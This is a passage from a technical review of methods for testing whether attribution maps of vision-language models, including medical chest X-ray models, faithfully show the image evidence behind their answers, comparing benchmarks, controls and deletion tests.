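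The share of samples retained also varies greatly between models. MedGemma-4B answered 58% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, and a third of those answers passed the filters. Gemma3-4B answered 85% correctly, but only 42 of its about 1,190 correct answers passed. The questions come from findings that experts had marked, so the correct answer is always "yes", and a model inclined to say "yes" looks accurate without using the image. The filters remove such answers, but they leave some models with many more samples than others. Because the averages weight all samples equally, the two MedGemma models account for 55% of the direct-answer results.

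The filters are also more likely to retain questions about large regions. Findings that span more than two anatomical regions account for 27.8% of the ImaGenome source questions and 44.7% of the retained ones, presumably because repainting more of the X-ray is more likely to change the answer.

Editing errors matter more when so few questions pass. RadEdit might leave an unnatural patch or remove healthy structures along with the disease, and either could flip the answer. If this happened for 1% of Gemma3-4B's correct answers on ImaGenome, it would affect about 12 questions, more than a quarter of the 42 retained. The background edits offer some protection, since a model that reacts to any repainting would fail the third filter, but they don't test repainting in the marked box. One could test this by repainting the box with the disease still present and requiring the answer to stay "yes".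 Repeating the edit several times would also remove answers that flipped by chance.

Work on other kinds of images suggests further checks. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes vehicles from driving scenes and discards an edit if a trace of the vehicle remains, such as the red glare of taillights on the road. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), which tests written explanations, measures changes inside and outside the target area to confirm that the editor changed only what it should. Running the filters again with a second image editor, as *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* did for its own evaluation, would show how many questions in MedGround-Bench depend on RadEdit.

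### The same idea outside chest X-rays

Xiong and colleagues chose chest X-rays because they knew of no other kind of medical image with both public expert boxes and a public editor that can change one region. Everyday photographs have both, but nobody seems to have used them to build an equivalent benchmark for current VLMs. The closest earlier work is the FPVG test of Reich and colleagues, which removes objects from the list a model receives as input. It needs no image editor but works only for models that take such a list.

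Jojic and Li (2026), in *Don't Just Look, Intervene*, use no human boxes. Their pipeline proposes candidate regions, perturbs each one and records how much the model's distribution over answers changes. It then combines the results from several judges into one set of regions per question. They use these regions to fine-tune VLMs, not to score attribution maps, and report more consistent gains than with other automatic labels. Combining judges would be a drawback for testing maps, because the resulting regions would not reflect the behavior of any particular model. Keeping each judge's regions separate would solve this, but the reference would then amount to a coarse occlusion map, which would favor similar attribution methods.

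*What Do They See?* (2026) uses inpainting to remove each detected object in turn from driving scenes, producing one altered image per object. With such images, one could apply the second filter to all objects in a scene instead of only those a person had marked.

### Asking the model to point

Many recent VLMs can output the coordinates of an object named in the prompt. *AnswerMap* uses these coordinates as the reference, so it needs no annotators or edited images. If a map shows where the model locates the object, the coordinates should fall where the map's values are high.

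The maps in that paper come from the strip questions described earlier, and each cell's score is the product of the "yes" probabilities of its row and column (the outer product). The method doesn't read the written reply to a question, but computes the probability from the scores $z$ that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the first token:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}.$$

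Narrow strips locate an object more precisely but show less context, which makes the question harder. A variant therefore combines a 3 × 3 grid with a 5 × 5 grid by multiplying their maps. It needs 16 questions, as many as a single 8 × 8 grid. The two grids divide each side of the image into seven pieces because their boundaries never coincide inside it.

The agreement test uses descriptions of objects from RefCOCOg, a collection of photographs in which each description refers to one object. Its AUC is the probability that the map ranks the cell containing the model's point above a random cell, so chance is 0.5. The deletion test is separate. It greys out the 8 highest-scoring cells of an 8 × 8 grid, an eighth of the image, and counts how often a correct answer changes. It uses 400 questions from TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, and 800 from GQA. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B:

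| Method | Agreement, AUC | Changed answers, TextVQA | Changed answers, GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 8 × 8 | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| AnswerMap, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 | 0.853 | 52.3% | not reported |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, "best" layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 18.3% | 4.2% |
| Rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
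| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The headline comparison, an AUC of 0.85 for AnswerMap against 0.38 for attention, makes attention look worse than it is. The 0.38 comes from the layer that the paper calls best, but the last layer has a higher AUC of 0.46. The "best" layer must have been best by another measure, probably the correlation between the map's average position and the model's point, which is 0.22 for that layer and −0.04 for the last. On the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, attention reached 0.634, which is above chance but still well below AnswerMap's 0.823.

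Two controls keep the model's point fixed and change the image that the strips come from. The AUC was exactly 0.500 with a blank image and 0.475 with another example's image, so the wording of the query alone cannot produce the agreement. These controls show that the map depends on the image, but a map from any good object detector would also pass them.

Such a detector would probably pass the agreement test as well. Qwen3-VL-4B points correctly for 94.5% of the RefCOCOg descriptions, so agreeing with the model is nearly the same as finding the described object. The few cases in which the model points at the wrong thing are the informative ones, because they distinguish a map that follows the model from one that finds the right object. Reporting the AUC for those cases alone would make the test much more convincing.

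On TextVQA, deleting AnswerMap's region changed six and a half times as many answers as deleting a random region, and on GQA five times as many. Blurring the cells on TextVQA instead of greying them gave almost the same result (54.0%). The advantage over occlusion is less certain. With at most 400 questions, each TextVQA rate has a sampling error of about 2.5 points, and on three other models the two methods were within a point of each other. AnswerMap's main advantage over occlusion in this test is that it needs fewer queries, since occlusion needs 65. As on V\*, a random region is also a weak baseline, because a map that finds any text in the photograph would often cover the answer.

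A changed answer does not always mean that the model lost evidence it needed. The paper split the TextVQA questions into those whose answer changed when the whole image was removed and those whose answer did not. Deleting AnswerMap's region changed 57.4% of answers in the first group, but also 22.0% in the second, where the model could evidently give the answer without any image. Random deletion changed only 2.4% of answers in the second group. Perhaps the model answers from its language prior when it has no image, but reads some other word when the relevant text is greyed out and the rest of the image is visible.

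The paper also tests whether the maps help the model, by adding a close-up of the highest-scoring region to the prompt. This corrected 50% of the 42 wrong answers in a set of 500 TextVQA questions, but a close-up of a random region corrected 38% of them. Overall accuracy rose from 91.6% to 92.4%, a net gain of four questions.

### Pointing and answering may use different evidence

When a model is asked to find "the truck on the snow bank", the point is the answer, so a map of where it would point is by definition a map of the answer. But when a VLM answers a question in words, the point cannot show what produced the answer. For example, it may answer "yes" to "Is the traffic light red?" because of the brake lights below, yet point at the lamp when asked to locate the traffic light, since only the second prompt requires it to find the lamp. AnswerMap's strip questions have the same weakness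 because they also ask where something is.

Evidence from inside VLMs suggests that the two tasks run partly on separate machinery. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) pairs each image with a copy from which a diffusion model has removed the object. It copies the activity of one attention head from the original into the run on the altered image and measures how much of the lost performance returns:

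$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{base}} - P_{\text{src}}}.$$

$P$ is the perplexity of the correct output, which is high when the model finds that output unlikely. The subscripts stand for the altered image, the altered image with the copied head, and the original. A value of 1 means that copying this one head fully restores the original perplexity. A few heads accounted for nearly the whole effect, and locating an object relied on a different subset of heads from naming it. Different heads can attend to the same patches, so this doesn't prove that the two tasks use different evidence, but it removes one reason to assume that they must use the same evidence.

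MedGround-Bench offers a more direct comparison, because its filters have already established which region each answer depends on. When Xiong and colleagues asked the models for the coordinates of the evidence behind their answers, the boxes had an IoU of 8.2% with the expert boxes on ImaGenome and a precision of 15%, compared with about 39% for a random location. Reference regions taken from the models' boxes would therefore have been wrong for most of these answers, even though the models were using the marked region.

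The output format may explain part of that failure. Precision rose to 47% when the models named the region in words and MedSAM outlined it. Formatting also had a large effect on the score of Lingshu-7B, a medical VLM that *AnswerMap* also tested. Its points were correct for 46.7% of the RefCOCOg descriptions. *AnswerMap* compares this with 57.7% for the average position of its map and concludes that the model has more information than it can express by pointing. But 30% of Lingshu-7B's replies contained no readable coordinates and counted as misses. About two thirds of the readable replies were correct, which is better than the map.

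It is therefore safest to treat the place a model points to as a candidate reference region and test it with the kind of filter that Xiong and colleagues applied to expert boxes. An evaluator would repaint that place, ask the original question again, and use the region as a reference only if the answer changes, and if it stays the same when the rest of the image changes.

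## Controls, and whether the tests agree

Even with a verified reference region, a score means little unless we know what a map with no information about the model would score, and whether a good map could score higher on the same test.

### What a useless map would score

The usual baseline is a random map, but a method's measured advantage over it depends on how the map is drawn. In *AnswerMap*'s deletion test on TextVQA, deleting the method's region changed 6.5 times as many answers as deleting a uniformly drawn random region. Deleting a random region that avoided everything the tested methods had highlighted changed only 3.3% of answers, which would have raised the ratio to 16. The uniform draw is the fairer baseline because a map made without any information about the evidence will sometimes cover it by chance.

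A random map is still too easy to beat if objects tend to appear in the same part of the image. *AnswerMap* also reduced each map to its average position and checked how often that point fell inside the box around the described object. The table shows the results for RefCOCOg and for CAVE, whose descriptions refer to things that look odd.

| Point | RefCOCOg | CAVE |
|---|---|---|
| Average position of AnswerMap's map | 67.5% | 71.3% |
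| Average position of attention | 40.0% | 57.2% |
| Centre of the image | 40.5% | 58.1% |
| Random point | 24.8% | 24.3% |

Attention seems to locate objects quite well when compared with a random point, but it shows no sign of doing so when compared with the centre of the image.

The attention itself need not be at the centre, though. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) ran four VLMs on 1,800 questions from Visual CoT and found that attention concentrates along the border of the image. It measures this by enrichment, the share of attention a set of patches receives divided by the set's share of all patches. In a 16 × 16 grid, the outermost ring has 60 of the 256 patches, or 23%, so its enrichment would be 2 if it received 47% of the attention. Attention spread evenly along all four edges averages to a position in the middle, which may partly explain the match in the table.

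Individual patches can distort a map in a similar way. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studied ten models on V\* and defined a sink as an image token outside the target box that receives more than 100 times an even share of attention. According to *AnswerMap*, such tokens are why attention's average position hardly moves when the query changes. The average of the method's own maps for other images is a better control for these biases than a centre map, because it has the same biases but no information about the image being explained.

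An even stricter control swaps the question or the word being explained. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) applied this control to the small words that introduce nouns in captions, such as "a" before "horse". It removed the region ranked highest in the map for "a" and measured how far the log-probability of "horse" fell. It then subtracted the average fall from removing the regions ranked highest in the maps for the caption's other small words. A method that draws the same map for every word scores zero.

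In an ordinary deletion test on these words, Grad-CAM scored 1.36 and DEX-AR, which combines attention gradients from all layers, scored 1.32. With the swap, Grad-CAM scored 0.35 and DEX-AR scored 0.12. Much of DEX-AR's deletion score evidently came from regions that matter to several words. One could run the same control on two questions about one photograph.

### Randomising the model

A control can also remove what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps after each step. If a map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what those layers had learned. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed much the same when the upper layers were randomized.

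A method that fails this check can still be useful. In CLEVR-XAI, guided backpropagation placed 58% of its score on the object in the question, while a map that only traced the edges of all objects would have placed about 16% there. Its scores must therefore reflect something about how the network combined the question with the image.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder et al., 2023) gives two reasons not to rank methods by this check. First, the lower layers keep their trained weights, and features that activate them strongly will probably still have a large effect after the layers above are randomized, so a faithful map of the altered network may resemble the original map. Second, a map of uninformative noise changes completely and gets an excellent score.

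For attention maps in a VLM, the outcome also depends on which layers are randomised. An attention map from layer 10 cannot change when only layers 11 and above are randomised, because it is computed before them, whereas attention rollout over all layers would change. This difference would result from which layers each method uses, and would be little evidence of which map is more faithful.

### Three tests on chest X-rays

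If every map fails a test, the fault may be in the test, so it helps to include a model that should pass. As such models, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, used two convolutional classifiers trained on chest X-rays, DenseNet121 and ResNet50, with Grad-CAM maps. The VLMs were Qwen3-VL-8B, the radiology model LLaVA-RAD and three versions of MedGemma-4B. Two of the MedGemma versions had extra training, one in layers 15 to 19 and the other in all layers, to make their answers more consistent when a question is rephrased, and the third was the original.

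#### Boxes in the wrong place

The first test used 637 questions from PadChest for which radiologists had drawn boxes. The attention map showed how strongly the final text token attended to each of 256 image tokens, averaged over all heads in the middle layers (10 to 20). The test kept only the top tenth of the map's values and compared each radiologist-drawn box with three control boxes: the same box shifted, a box placed far away, and a box of random size.

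For the original MedGemma, attention coverage was 0.037 for the true box, 0.042 for the shifted box, 0.052 for the distant box and 0.048 for the randomly sized box. The true box also had the lowest coverage for the other two versions of MedGemma and across a sweep of nine groups of layers.

This shows that attention is not concentrated in the marked region, but not that attention is low there because the region contains the evidence. The heart and lungs fill the middle of a chest X-ray, so a box far from a finding is often nearer the border. Attention that is concentrated at the border on every image, whatever the question, would produce the same order.

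#### Radiologists' outlines

The second test used 643 samples from CheXlocalize, with pixel masks for ten conditions. No VLM map placed more than 22% of its score inside the mask. The highest point of the rollout map fell inside the mask in 0.3% of cases, and that of Qwen3-VL's attention map never did. Sadanandan and Behzadan count this as a failure of the VLMs because both classifiers' maps clearly beat shuffled versions of themselves on every measure.

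However, one of the two classifiers placed only 20.9% of its score inside the mask, so 22% is not low for this test. Its highest point fell inside the mask in 37.5% of cases, compared with 44% to 51% for MedGemma maps that multiply attention by its gradient. Several MedGemma maps also did better than their shuffled versions. Shuffling lowered the pointing-game score by 12.5 percentage points for the classifier and by 17.1 for the gradient-based maps of one MedGemma version. Some of the VLM maps therefore meet the standard that the classifier passed.

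#### Hiding one patch at a time

The third test doesn't use the radiologists' marks. It fills each of the 256 patches with grey in turn and records

$$\delta_{r,c} = m_{\text{orig}} - m_{\text{occluded}},$$

where $m$ is the margin by which the model prefers its answer, and $r$ and $c$ are the patch's row and column. The result is an occlusion map of the whole X-ray. The table compares it with raw attention on PadChest. The first column of numbers is the rank correlation between the two maps, and the others show how much of each falls inside the radiologists' box.

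| Model | Correlation | Occlusion effect in the box | Attention in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, layers 15 to 19 retrained | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, all layers retrained | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | 0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

All the confidence intervals exclude zero. LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation, but it gives the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so its occlusion map has very little to correlate with. Qwen3-VL has the most attention inside the box, so a test against the boxes alone would have ranked its attention map first, but hiding patches there hardly affects its answers.

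The other methods did no better on MedGemma. Attention, rollout, attention times gradient and integrated gradients all had correlations between −0.18 and −0.28 with the absolute size of the occlusion effects. Winsor-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, had correlations between −0.06 and 0.05.

The correlation for RISE was only 0.01, which is surprising because RISE also hides parts of the image and measures the change in output. Sadanandan and Behzadan explain that the models barely respond to random masks. But hiding one patch removes far less of the image than a random mask does, so the occlusion maps may be largely noise. Noise pulls a correlation towards zero and wouldn't make it negative, so the negative sign on PadChest is probably real, and the paper reports that no fill made it positive. The strength of the relationship is less clear, since a value of −0.1 could come from a much stronger relationship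 or a negligible one. Correlating the occlusion maps for two different fills would show how high the correlation could get.

On a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, the correlations for the three MedGemma versions were 0.061, 0.061 and 0.053. Attention therefore barely predicts the effect of single patches in these models, and the claim that it points away from the evidence holds for only one of the two datasets.

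#### The models that passed

*Attention Without Grounding* reports in its overview figure that the classifiers pass all three tests, but its patch-occlusion results cover only VLMs. Its most striking finding, the negative correlation, therefore has no positive control. The classifiers also used Grad-CAM, while the main VLM maps used attention. A pass by the classifiers shows that the test can detect a good map, but not whether the VLMs or the attention maps cause the failures.

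An additional insertion test did include a classifier, DenseNet121, as a positive control. Its area under the insertion curve was 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random ranking. This difference of 0.024 is statistically significant but small for a positive control, and none of the five VLMs differed from random by more than that. The test can therefore barely distinguish good maps from bad ones.

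On some benchmarks, a deletion test that measures accuracy would also give good and bad attribution maps similar scores. For example, *Seeing without Looking* reports that removing a substantial fraction of the image tokens hardly lowers VLMs' scores on a widely used hallucination benchmark.

Sadanandan and Behzadan used a more direct check for CheXagent, a chest X-ray VLM whose attention they could not read. They greyed out the radiologists' box, then a random region of the same size, and compared the effects on the model's margin. The difference was 0.038 on PadChest, with a confidence interval that includes zero, and 0.568 on VinDr-CXR. The VinDr-CXR difference rose to 0.692 when they used blur instead, so the grey patch was not the cause. This comparison doesn't need an attribution map, so an evaluator could run it first to check whether the model depends on the boxes enough for them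 to serve as a reference.

### One random draw is not enough

In a deletion test, each image can have its own random region, so lucky and unlucky draws average out over the questions. This averaging fails when a single random choice applies to the whole experiment. For example, many VLM maps use only selected attention heads, and researchers compare them with one random set of heads used for every question.

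Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, measured how much such random sets vary. They picked 12 sets of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B based on each head's attention to a region named in a prompt. Each set had 100 heads, about 9% of the model's total. They compared each set with at least 20 random sets that matched its number of heads in each layer.

The steering test forces a set of attention heads to attend to one picture in a 2 × 2 grid. The score is the probability of the correct answer when the heads attend to the correct picture, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one. The selected sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17, while random sets scored between −0.34 and 0.84. No selected set reliably beat its random sets. Two earlier studies of such heads each used one random set. With only one, a study could have concluded that its heads were far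 better or far worse than random, depending on which set it drew.

One can see the problem in the formula for the p-value. If $b$ of $R$ random sets score at least as high as the selected one, then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}.$$

With one random set, $p$ cannot be lower than 0.5. It takes 19 to reach 0.05.

The necessity test blocks the heads from attending to the image and measures how far the probability of the correct answer falls. The best two selected sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, while 250 random sets for each averaged 0.002 and −0.001. Kadir and Sonntag also blocked heads chosen to do general damage, including whole layers and random sets of up to 400 heads, and these scored at most 0.025. The two tests therefore give different results for the same heads. A pilot suggests that some selected sets would stand out from random ones if the steering were weaker, so the difference may partly come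 from the strength of the steering.

### The same methods under different tests

The next table collects test results from across the literature. A dash means the test did not include the method or the result is not comparable. In the two rows for Wahba and colleagues, the score is the average fall in log-probability during deletion, so a higher value favours the map.

| Test | Relevance propagation | Gradient-weighted attention | Grad-CAM | Rollout | Raw attention |
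|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI, Relation Network: share of the map on the target (higher is better) | 0.85 | – | 0.09 | – | – |
| MedGround-Bench, six VLMs: overlap with ImaGenome boxes, % (higher is better) | 5.7 | 39.2 (whole image) | 34.5 | 2.7 | 15.9 (best head) |
| Chefer and colleagues, LXMERT: deletion area (lower is better) | – | 51.1 | 59.2 | 57.2 | 54.2 |
| Xing and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5: deletion area on MMStar (lower is better) | – | 0.869 | 0.689 | – | – |
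| Wahba and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5: deletion on VQAv2 (higher is better) | – | 0.46 | 0.45 | – | 0.44 |
| Wahba and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B: deletion on VQAv2 (higher is better) | – | 0.65 | 0.75 | – | 0.80 |
| *AnswerMap*, Qwen3-VL-4B: changed answers on TextVQA, % (higher is better; random 8.2) | – | 36.8 | – | 9.5 | 18.3 (last layer) |
| Yuan and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B: insertion area on MMMU (higher is better) | – | – | – | 0.627 (second of eight) | – |
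| Sadanandan and Behzadan, MedGemma: correlation with occlusion effects (higher is better) | – | – | – | −0.26 | −0.26 |

Relevance propagation led on CLEVR-XAI and did badly on MedGround-Bench. The two tests differ in the model, the propagation rules, the reference region and the scoring method, so no single cause explains the reversal. The threshold that turns a map into boxes probably doesn't fully explain the reversal either. Only 23% of the area the method marked on ImaGenome lay inside the expert boxes, compared with 39% expected for a random location. A threshold could make the boxes too large or too small, but it wouldn't by itself move them away from the evidence.

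**Gradient-weighted attention** performed best in its original test on LXMERT but much worse than Grad-CAM when Xing and colleagues tested it on LLaVA-1.5. The change of model alone can't explain this, because Wahba and colleagues' version, Chefer-CAM, matched Grad-CAM on LLaVA-1.5. The remaining possible causes are the implementation, the target score, the questions and the fill for removed regions. Xing and colleagues tracked selected words of the model's own open-ended answer and blurred the removed regions, while Wahba and colleagues tracked the annotated answer and used a mean colour. Neither study varied these factors one at a time on the other's data.

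**Rollout** was competitive in Yuan and colleagues' tests but close to random in *AnswerMap*'s. The choice of fill can't explain the weak result, because rollout changed 9.5% of answers with both grey and blur. Response length is a more likely cause. Yuan and colleagues explained long written reasoning, and their own method gained most from adding up paths through earlier words, which rollout also does. Short TextVQA answers have few earlier words, so adding up these paths helps little.

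A **raw attention** map depends heavily on which token's attention it uses. In Kadir and Sonntag's multiple-choice test, blocking one set of heads only at the words of the question and the answer options lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.140. Blocking the same heads only at the last token changed nothing. A map of the last token's attention, like the one Sadanandan and Behzadan used, may therefore show connections that the answer doesn't need. The right token to use depends on the task. When Wahba and colleagues blocked selected heads only at the position that predicts the next word of a caption, the word's log-probability fell by 0.21 to 1.75, which shows that in captioning the model does use the image at that position.

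The results also depend on the model. Attention's agreement with the location the model pointed to was below chance in Qwen3-VL-4B but above chance in the 8B version. The choice of reference also affects the results, which differed for CheXagent between two sets of radiologists' boxes.

### Disagreement measured directly

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, from 2022, Krishna and colleagues proposed simple measures of how far two explanations of one prediction differ. The most basic is the share of features that both place in their top $k$:

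$$\text{agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(a) \cap \text{top}_k(b)|}{k}.$$

Stricter measures of agreement also require the features to have the same sign or rank. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* reports frequent disagreement between popular methods on tabular data, text and images, and the practitioners interviewed for it had no principled way to resolve it. Such disagreement doesn't show that either map is wrong. In the two-cup example, the necessity map and the sufficiency map disagree completely, and both are correct.

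Disagreement between metrics is a bigger problem, because metrics are used to decide which map is better. *WISH* ran seven methods on six VLMs with the same images, so the disagreement can be measured from its results. A tally of its rounded results puts Grad-CAM ahead of Chefer-CAM in 26 of 48 comparisons, behind in 20 and tied in two. Which method does better depends on the model, the dataset and whether the metric is deletion or insertion.

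On VQAv2, deletion and insertion ranked the seven methods similarly for five of the models, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.96. For Qwen3-VL-8B the correlation was zero. Chefer-CAM came last on deletion and third on insertion, and DEX-AR did the reverse. The two tests used different fills, a mean colour for deletion and blur for insertion, which may partly explain the disagreement.

Location scores can rank attribution methods differently even when the maps and reference masks are identical. For LLaVA-1.5 on PASCAL VOC photographs, one score was the overlap between the object's mask and a region derived from each map, and DEX-AR scored 40.5% to 20.0% for attention times gradient. Another score was the share of the map's total attribution inside the same mask, without a threshold, and DEX-AR scored 31.5% to 52.2% for attention times gradient. DEX-AR's maps cover more of the object,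 but they also place more of their total attribution outside it.

How a map is processed can matter more than its source. Wahba and colleagues built maps from randomly chosen heads and applied their own smoothing steps. These maps overlapped with objects by 17.4% on average, compared with 16.6% and 14.0% for their versions of Grad-CAM and Chefer-CAM. Grad-CAM did better on the deletion test, scoring 1.54 against 1.05 for the random heads. A filter that removes isolated points evidently makes a map look more like an object, whether or not the heads used to build the map matter to the answer.

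Heads that locate an object well may also have little influence on the word for it. When Wahba and colleagues blocked the heads that best fit the object's true mask, the effect on the word was at most 37% of the effect of blocking the heads that *WISH* selects. *WISH* has an advantage here because its score approximates the effect of blocking a head. Still, the gap suggests that a location test and an intervention can select different parts of the same model.

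To find which choice causes a disagreement, one has to vary each choice separately. Kadir and Sonntag did this for their 100 selected heads. Selections made from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads. Changing the image collection left a median of 84 in common, rephrasing the question left 55, and reading attention from a different token left 49. Two random sets would share about nine. A similar experiment on attribution maps could cross two models with two implementations, target scores, fills and thresholds to show which of them explains the conflicts in the table.

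Benchmark averages may hide differences between inputs. *AnswerMap* cites a 2026 study by Song and colleagues, *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous*, for the finding that the faithfulness of attention varies from one input to the next. If so, two studies could use the same model, method and metric and still reach different conclusions because their questions differ in how often a single region decides the answer.
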